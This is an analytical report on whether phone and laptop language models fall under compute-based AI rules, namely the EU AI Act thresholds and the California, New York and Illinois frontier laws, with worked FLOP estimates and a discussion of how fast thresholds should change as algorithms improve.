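The largest models that a gaming computer can run take slightly less training compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training a dense model with 32 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. One with 40 billion parameters would need 42 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, and one with 4 billion would need more than 400 trillion. Phone and laptop models are therefore very unlikely to reach the threshold unless the count includes the compute used to train other, larger models.

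### How the EU measures training compute

Heim and Koessler pointed out in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute. The European Commission set out its own rules a year later, in the Annex to its guidelines. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, the threshold for general-purpose models was still 10^23 FLOP in July 2026.

The Annex defines training compute in two ways. Developers count only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. To decide whether it passes the systemic-risk threshold, they count cumulative compute, which broadly means all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Most of the Annex's detailed rules concern the cumulative count, so it is less clear how they apply to a small model near 10^23.

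Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. The stricter consultation draft presumed an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so training a model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic may save money but does not lower the count.

The Annex describes two methods. The architecture-based method counts operations from the model's design, usually with the 6ND formula. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips the developer used, the number of seconds they ran, their peak speed in FLOP/s, and their average utilization, the share of that peak speed they achieved.

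The two methods can agree closely. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model in its draft, the AI Office calculated 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP from the formula. The hardware method gave 2.1 × 10^22, based on 35,000 hours on A100 chips at 56% utilization.

Estimates based on chip-hours can also give different results from the formula based on parameters and training tokens. One of the reference models in the final guidelines has 1 billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The European Commission assumed the chips ran at half their peak speed and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the formula, a model of that size would need 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the list. More likely, the chips ran well below half their peak speed or also did other work, such as running a larger model to help train the small one.

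### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation, a common way to make a capable small model, means training that model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student's training compute depends heavily on what the count includes. For example, a developer might use a teacher with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, to generate 1 trillion tokens of text, and then train a student with 4 billion parameters on that text.

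| Step | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Running the teacher to write the text | 8 × 10^23 |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 |

The model is below the EU's lowest threshold if the count includes only the compute used to train the student. The total is well above 10^23 FLOP if it also includes the compute used to generate text with the teacher, and above 10^25 FLOP if it includes the compute used to train the teacher.

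The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Compute used to generate text with the teacher, known as synthetic data, does count toward the systemic-risk threshold if the text is not public. A developer who generates 100 samples and discards all but the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Synthetic data that anyone can access does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

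These rules apply to the cumulative count. Under the narrower definition for general-purpose models, the compute used to generate the teacher's text probably does not count, because this happens before the student's parameters start to change. The student in the example would then be at 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold, even though the developer used over 30 times as much compute to produce its training data. If the teacher instead runs alongside the student during training and supplies its probabilities for each possible next token, its calculations feed into every update, but the Annex does not make clear whether they contribute "directly".

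Lawyers have also read the rules differently. A 2025 post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, states that developers of distilled or quantized versions must take the original model's compute into account. This contradicts the Annex on distillation, which lets developers leave out the teacher's training. For quantization, the post reaches a similar result to the guidelines, which treat whatever a company develops from its own large training run as the same model. The guidelines mention distillation in the same passage, so a student that a company distills from its own larger model might also count as the same model.

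### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merging and pruning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, and the 6ND formula also applies to it. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of the main training run. Apart from a small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%. They recommended leaving fine-tuning out of a model's compute total, partly because many different developers may fine-tune the same model. The EU includes fine-tuning by the original developer.

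Anyone else is subject to the one-third rule for modifications. If they neither know nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for most small models. Reaching that figure with an 8-billion-parameter model would require training on nearly 700 billion tokens. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the same model on 100 million tokens uses about 1/7,000 of that compute.

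In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The formula can underestimate the compute this takes, because the model may write many attempts that never lead to an update. The Annex has no explicit rule for counting these attempts, but its rule on discarded synthetic data suggests that they belong in the cumulative count. The Annex excludes the compute used to train a separate grading model but does not mention the compute used to run one.

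Merging combines the parameters of several models, for example by averaging them. This takes almost no compute, but the cumulative count includes the training compute of every merged model. The same rule applies when a developer starts from another model's parameters instead of random numbers.

Pruning means removing parts of a trained model to make it smaller, usually followed by more training. The Annex does not mention pruning, but the rule on reusing existing parameters seems to apply. A 4-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3 8B would then start with a cumulative count of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while a model of the same size distilled from Llama 3 8B would start from zero, even if the two were equally capable.

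### Thomson as a worked example

*Thomson* contains a full calculation of training compute by the hardware-based method. Thomson Reuters and its partners further trained two open-weight models from Alibaba, mainly for legal, tax and news work. The smaller, Thomson-1.0-Small, is based on Qwen3.6-35B, which can run on a gaming computer when stored at 4 bits per parameter.

The developers calculated the compute for each stage separately. In the first stage, for example, 128 Nvidia B200 chips ran for 339,984 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the developers put utilization at 85%, which gives 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

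| Stage of training Thomson-1.0-Small | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on text | 85% | 8.3 × 10^22 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 66% | 0.07 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, two stages | 35% and 56% | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| Running the models that graded the answers | 35% and 56% | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Total | | 16.3 × 10^22 |

Reinforcement learning and grading make up almost half of the total. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's 1%, because the total leaves out Alibaba's original training of the model, which probably took much more compute. But reinforcement learning alone can bring a developer close to 10^23 FLOP.

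The weakest part of this estimate is the utilization. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on another model, reports an average of 21% during the main training run and a peak of 31%. *Thomson* mentions 30% as a conservative assumption, and at that rate Thomson-1.0-Small would have taken 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold instead of above it.

A check with the formula suggests that 85% is far too high. The report describes this check but does not give a result. The larger model, Thomson-1.0-Large, uses 17 billion parameters per token, and the developers budgeted 200 billion tokens for its further training on text. The formula gives 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while the hardware method gave 2.5 × 10^23, about 12 times as much. The 85% may measure how much of the time the chips were busy rather than how close they came to their peak speed. An error this large is far outside the 30% margin that the EU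 allows, so the published total of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP is weak evidence that the small model's extra training crossed the threshold.

The totals also leave out the compute Alibaba used to train the original models, which the Annex would include in a cumulative count. Including it probably would not change the developers' conclusion that both models are below 10^25 FLOP. Even with the published figure of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the additional training, Thomson-1.0-Large would reach 10^25 only if Alibaba had trained the original on more than 90 trillion tokens.

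## Which small models fall under existing laws

Among the EU and US laws that use compute thresholds, only the EU AI Act covers models that run on phones and laptops. California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times the compute needed to train the largest models a gaming computer can run. The EU's duties for small models mostly concern documentation and copyright, and developers can avoid several of them by choosing an open-source license.

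### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

The 10^23 FLOP test comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act itself. It covers models that generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission derived it from one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify as general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

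The test is only an indication. The Commission gives examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP that are still too narrow to be general-purpose, such as models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in missing parts of a picture or generate music. Phones already use AI for some of these tasks, including dictation and photo editing, and those models can stay outside the rules however much compute their developers used.

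Among models below 10^23 FLOP, distilled models are the most likely to count as general-purpose anyway, because they can be versatile with little training compute of their own. The developer of a capable distilled model trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP can't be sure it is exempt, although the Commission expects models below the threshold to count as general-purpose only rarely.

### Why the Commission raised the threshold

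The threshold of 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft would have covered many more small models. A dense model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on 1.7 trillion tokens, a tenth of the tokens it needs to reach 10^23. The lower threshold would have included the draft's example of a model with 1.1 billion parameters and a previous-generation Liquid AI model of the same size as LFM2.5-1.2B.

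The European Commission could have excluded research models more precisely by clarifying how the Act's existing provisions apply to universities. The Act only covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and it excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The Commission instead raised the threshold for everyone, which also benefited small commercial models. The reference model with 3.8 billion parameters, for example, falls below the new threshold, although the Commission describes its reference models as widely used.

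The relief was short-lived for some developers because overtraining brought small models back within the rules. One of these models, LFM2.5-1.2B, came out six months after the guidelines.

### Duties in the two EU tiers

The EU has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and adds more for models with systemic risk. Open-source models are exempt from part of the first set.

| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with open-source exemption | Model with systemic risk |
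|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
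| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

The duties for ordinary general-purpose models do not require a developer to test whether a model is dangerous or to get permission before releasing it. The technical documentation must describe the training, the testing and the results of any evaluation, but the authorities see it only if they ask. For a small developer, the copyright policy and the training summary may be the hardest duties to meet, since they require knowing what was in trillions of tokens of text.

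### When a small model could count as a systemic risk

The Act itself sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training begins. The developer can then argue that the model does not match the most advanced models, using evidence such as benchmark scores.

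A developer that contests a model's classification as a systemic risk must prove its case, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the challenge. According to the Commission, a model with dangerous capabilities keeps the classification even if it has good safeguards. The safeguards only help the developer meet the duties that follow.

The Act judges high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat this standard as fixed, so it rises as those models improve. A gaming computer can now run a model more capable than the original GPT-4, but GPT-4 is no longer among the most advanced models. As long as local models stay months behind the frontier, their capabilities alone are unlikely to put them in the top tier, even if those capabilities would have worried a regulator in 2023.

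The Commission can also impose the EU's strictest duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP by designating it as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Since impact is enough, a model with modest capabilities that is preinstalled on hundreds of millions of phones could in principle qualify. The developer could ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

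### The open-source exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use. The license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because, as the European Commission points out, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

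Many open-weight models do not meet these conditions. The Commission rules out licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require additional permission once a product has a certain number of users. It also counts a model as paid if the license is free for academics but not for businesses, or free only up to a certain scale of use. A license may still forbid specific dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users.

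LFM2.5-1.2B probably fails the test. Its license covers only organizations with up to $10 million in annual revenue, a limit very similar to the restrictions on the Commission's list. Liquid AI, an American company, would then have all five duties that apply to the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, including appointing a representative in the EU. If it removed the revenue limit and met the other conditions, it would have only two duties. The choice of license can therefore affect a small model developer's duties more than a large change in training compute.

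A developer can also lose the exemption by requiring people to hand over personal data in exchange for a model. The Commission treats this as a form of payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. A developer can sell support and keep the exemption if people can use the model without buying it.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning of a dense model keeps the number of parameters the same, so the company passes this threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

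Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning on a large company archive | 10 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 |

The company would have to train on 500 times as much text to become a provider. Reaching the threshold of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $170,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler used. Many businesses could afford that, but few would have a reason to do it. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says it is mainly meant for the future.

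Companies that cannot estimate the original model's training compute face a stricter rule in this example, because their fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about a seventh of the one that would otherwise apply.

Whether the developers of Thomson-1.0-Small count as providers can depend on how much compute Alibaba used to train the original model. Their published estimate for their additional training is almost five times the fallback threshold, so they would be providers if that threshold applied. But if the original model used 3 billion parameters per token and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, a third of its training compute would be 2.2 × 10^23, more than the developers' estimate, and they would not be providers.

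A company that becomes a provider has duties only for what it changed. It has to document the modification and summarize the new training data, but it does not have to reconstruct the original developer's records. The test applies to each modifier's compute separately, so several unrelated developers could modify a model one after another, each using a fifth of the original compute, without any of them becoming a provider by this test.

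### A model inside a phone's operating system

A phone maker that ships a language model with its operating system may be the model's provider. According to the European Commission, that depends on who developed the model, on whose behalf, and who first offered it in the EU.

| How the phone maker got the model | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| Developed it in-house | Phone maker |
| Had another company develop it and sells it under its own name | Phone maker |
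| Obtained it from a developer that supplies it in the EU | Original developer |
| Obtained it outside the EU from a developer that has not ruled out use in the EU | Original developer |
| Obtained it outside the EU from a developer that has clearly ruled out use in the EU | Phone maker |

Google develops Gemma and makes Pixel phones, so it is the provider of the Gemma model on a Pixel. Adapting the model to the phone's chip does not create a second model under the Commission's broad definition. If another phone maker used Gemma, Google would normally remain the provider unless the phone maker's changes passed the one-third test.

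The phone maker would still be responsible for the assistant, photo editor or other product that contains the model. The Act calls such a product an AI system, and the rules for AI systems generally depend on what the system does. Since August 2, 2026, for example, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and developers have had to label AI-generated images, video and audio, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A phone assistant therefore has to identify itself as an AI even if its model took far less than 10^23 FLOP to train. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

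### EU enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, order changes to a model and fine developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a small developer's fine could exceed its entire annual revenue. The Commission must consider the circumstances of each case when setting a fine.

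The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests show that the office now expects developers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose, prepared the documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply.

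Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, which suggests that some of the requests went to developers in the lower tier. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. A company that puts a small model in its app could use the last channel to report a developer that had not supplied the required documentation.

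The Commission probably can't examine every small model. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP. The unit is likely to concentrate on the most capable models, and developers of small models may hear from the AI Office mainly through written questions.

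Developers who put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They do not have to retrain a model if they can no longer recover information about its training data, but they must disclose and justify the gap. LFM2.5-1.2B came out in January 2026, so its developer had to comply from the start.

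### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first of three similar state laws. New York rewrote its RAISE Act on the same model with *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three laws define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and has to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer". It also has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments. A company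 with that much revenue does not come under these laws unless it has trained a model above the compute threshold.

The main differences are in timing and oversight, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties in 2028 |
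| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A dense model with 40 billion parameters, about the largest that fits on an RTX 5090, would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. No developer of a local model needs to worry about reaching that threshold now. These laws also don't cover every model from a company that has trained a frontier model. If Google is a large frontier developer, it has to publish a framework for its frontier models, but the framework doesn't have to cover the small Gemma model on a Pixel phone.

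California's whistleblower protections are an exception because they define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, a category with no compute threshold. They cover employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of these employees had good reason to think that the company's laptop model could help someone make a biological weapon, the law would protect them for reporting it, even though the rest of the law would not require the company to assess that model. California encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving models below the threshold.

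The three laws count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. If a company trained a very large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then pruned it until it fit on a laptop, the smaller model would seem to remain a frontier model because the original's compute would still count. The teacher's compute would probably not count toward a distilled model's total, because the student is a new model and the laws do not mention the compute used to train or run its teacher.

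An outsider who fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer must have personally used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. An earlier Illinois amendment explicitly covered unaffiliated people who modify a model, making them frontier developers only if they met the definition for their own modified version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted law, omits that passage but still refers to someone who trains a model using the required computing power, so the result is probably the same.

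At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Developers of small models do not have to take part.

### The distillation clause New York dropped

New York nearly enacted a law that could have covered small models distilled from large ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition required more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. The second covered any model distilled from one that met the first definition, if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

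New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the entire article, and its new definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. When the Act takes effect in January 2027, it will cover a distilled model only if that model's own training passes 10^26 operations.

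The removed clause would have covered few local models anyway. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly enough to train a dense model with 32 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens. At the same prices, a phone model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens from a larger model, would have cost about $17,000. Prices have probably fallen since 2024, so the larger training run would probably now cost less than $5 million.

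The bill also limited its duties to developers who had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a startup that distilled another company's model would have been exempt. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher, which a much smaller model rarely has. The clause was aimed at a large AI company releasing a cheaper version of its own best model, and it could have applied to a local model only if that model was unusually expensive.

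### Four small models under each law

The following four cases apply these rules to a phone model, two larger models for home computers and a hobbyist's modification. The second model matches Llama 3 8B in size and amount of training data, but it is newly released under a license that meets the EU's open-source conditions. The third is a 32-billion-parameter student model trained from scratch on 1 trillion tokens of private text generated by another company's 400-billion-parameter teacher model. In the fourth case, a hobbyist fine-tunes the second model on 100 million tokens.

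| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose duties | EU systemic-risk duties | State frontier laws | RAISE distillation clause (dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 2.0 × 10^23 | Probably all five | No | No | No |
| Open-source model, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | Copyright policy and training summary | No | No | No |
| Distilled model, 32 billion parameters | 1.9 × 10^23, or 9.9 × 10^23 including the teacher's writing | Yes, number depends on license | No | No | No |
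| Hobbyist's fine-tune | 4.8 × 10^18 added | No | No | No | No |

The developer of the smallest of the three complete models has the most duties, because of the model's license. The 8-billion-parameter model took more than three times as much compute to train, but its developer has only two duties.

The distilled model is the least certain case. With half as much training text, training it would take just under 10^23 FLOP, and the general-purpose duties would probably not apply. With ten times the original amount, training the student and running the teacher would together take 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Slightly more text would put a model that runs on a gaming computer in the EU's highest tier, even though 80% of the compute would have gone into generating its training data. The developer could avoid this by publishing the data, because compute used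 to generate public synthetic text does not count toward the threshold.

The result could also change if the same company made the student and the teacher, because the European Commission might then treat them as one model. If the teacher were a systemic-risk model, the company could have the same duties for the student, regardless of how much compute the student's own training used. But the rule that leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total suggests that the Commission sees them as separate models. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle the question.

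The hobbyist's training compute is 50,000 times below the one-third threshold, so the hobbyist has no duties as a provider. Someone above the threshold might still be exempt, because the Act applies only to models supplied as part of a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial, since companies often give models away to promote their business, but a person sharing a weekend project has a good case for exemption.

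## Whether thresholds should fall, rise or stay as training becomes more efficient

The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can build an equally capable model with less compute, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, since more developers can afford a training run above the threshold. The direction matters for small models because the largest ones that run on a gaming computer already take almost 10^25 FLOP to train.

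### The argument for lowering thresholds

Suppose that models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, and that reaching this level takes T(0) FLOP today. If better methods divide the compute needed by g every year, a threshold that tracks the same capability has to follow the equation

T(t) = T(0) / g^t

where t is the number of years from now. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies this reasoning to a ban on training. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote the treaty proposal that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below a threshold, Barnett argues, governments have to lower it. If this continued until a single consumer graphics card was enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

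The time a threshold takes to fall depends heavily on g.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years from 10^25 to 10^24 | Years from 10^25 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If g is 3, a threshold that starts at the EU's systemic-risk level would fall low enough to cover many laptop models in about two years and phone models such as LFM2.5-1.2B within four.

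Another reason for caution about high thresholds, according to Heim and Koessler, is that developers keep finding ways to improve models after the main training run. Earlier research estimated that these methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model that is harmless at release could therefore become dangerous later with no change in its original training compute. Heim and Koessler expect these gains to have limits, but suggest that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for them.

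The falling threshold works only if somebody can estimate g, small models benefit from the savings, and the dangerous level of capability stays the same.

### Estimates of the yearly saving

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the Chinchilla equation, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. They then replaced both with "effective" amounts that grow each year:

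N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of the model, Y0 is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are growth rates the researchers estimated from the data. A newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. Using hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, the researchers found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, so g is about 2.8. Over the whole period, the compute needed fell by a factor of 22,000.

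The effects of better methods and bigger budgets are hard to separate in this kind of data, because the newest models usually had both. Whitfill later suggested that correcting for this might cut the total by a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, which Epoch AI also uses for its Capabilities Index. They then assumed that capability, C, depends on training compute, F, in a simple way:

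C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its training methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

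The estimate of g is very uncertain, with a full range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The two older Llama generations implied a g of 4 or 5, while Llama 3.1 implied 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their central estimate rose to 9 when they looked at the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable ones.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a blog post by Scher, the lead author of the treaty proposal. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with capability scores from Artificial Analysis for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. This gave a g of 16 to 60.

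| Source | What it measures | g |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Progress with data and model size held fixed | 1.6 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of the most capable models | 6 (range 1–50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of models with the best methods | 9 (range 3–40) |
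| MIRI | Test scores of the models using the least compute, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions of progress. The lowest leaves out gains from better data, while the highest includes gains from everything developers do after the main training run. Newer models' scores may also come partly from benchmark tuning and from long reasoning, which makes the models more expensive to run.

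MIRI's figure also depends on which models have known training compute. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Scher accepted that leaving out closed models is a weakness but expected it to make the estimate too low. A few unusually compute-heavy models, such as Grok 3, can affect the slope, but Scher still found steep slopes without them.

Several other estimates are close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 and a study of open-model prices that found about 3 after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. Barnett uses the whole range from 3 to 60.

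Qwen 3.5 Flash, which can run on a home computer, provides a rough check. It came out nearly three years after GPT-4 and scores 19 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If it uses 3 billion parameters per token and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, its training took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That would make g at least 3.3, and higher after accounting for Qwen's higher score. But this calculation would leave out the compute of any larger model that helped with the training.

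A g of about 3 is therefore a reasonable low estimate for overall progress, and nobody can rule out 10 or more. Over three years, the difference between a g of 3 and a g of 60 compounds to a factor of 8,000. If a law lowered its threshold automatically, the threshold would therefore depend almost entirely on which study lawmakers chose.

### Whether small models get the same savings

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the factor of 22,000. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much more compute the models without them needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested, the combined reduction at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

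Much of the rest seems to come from inventions that save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. The main one is the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers extended this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical large training run in 2023, and estimated that the change of design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. They concluded that developers with large budgets had gained more from algorithmic progress than those with small ones.

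Here, "small" refers to training compute, not the number of parameters. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and very little compute. LFM2.5-1.2B took more compute than the large 2023 training run in the study, so the weak gains at the bottom of the scale are little evidence about it. The study also extrapolates far beyond its experiments, and the result depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM.

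The study casts doubt on using past progress to set a future threshold. The efficiency of a series of modern models appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but measuring it against an ordinary transformer shows a constant twofold advantage with no yearly growth. Developers have already switched to transformers and cannot make that gain again. If future inventions also work best in very large training runs, g will be lower at 10^23 FLOP than at 10^25, so a threshold based on the same g at every level would fall too fast. Ho and colleagues considered this possibility but had too little data to test it.

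Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the student's own total leaves out the teacher's contribution. The EU's count leaves out the teacher's training too, so the compute that a regulator counts for a small distilled model could instead fall faster than the published estimates of g suggest.

Test scores are also an uncertain guide to dangerous abilities. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks lack realism and are probably weighted toward mathematics and reasoning. A small model could catch up on these tests while lacking the factual knowledge or persistence that a harmful project needs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning methods may have been equivalent to using up to ten times more pre-training compute, but a phone is too slow to benefit fully from them.

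### Whether the dangerous level of capability is fixed

Heim and Koessler accept that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower thresholds, but argue that the pace of that progress is only an upper limit on how fast thresholds should fall. The same abilities in a model may become less dangerous if society gets better at dealing with them. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is less useful to an attacker once companies have used similar models to find and fix those flaws.

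This can be added to the formula. Let a be the factor by which society's adaptation raises the tolerable level each year, measured in the compute needed to reach it. The threshold then becomes

T(t) = T(0) × (a / g)^t

If g is 3 and a is 2, the threshold takes more than 11 years to fall from 10^25 to 10^23, compared with 4.2 years without adaptation. If a equals g, the threshold stays the same, and if a is larger than g, it rises. Nobody has measured a, and it could be below 1, for instance if more people wanted to use AI to cause harm. The threshold would then have to fall even faster than it would without adaptation.

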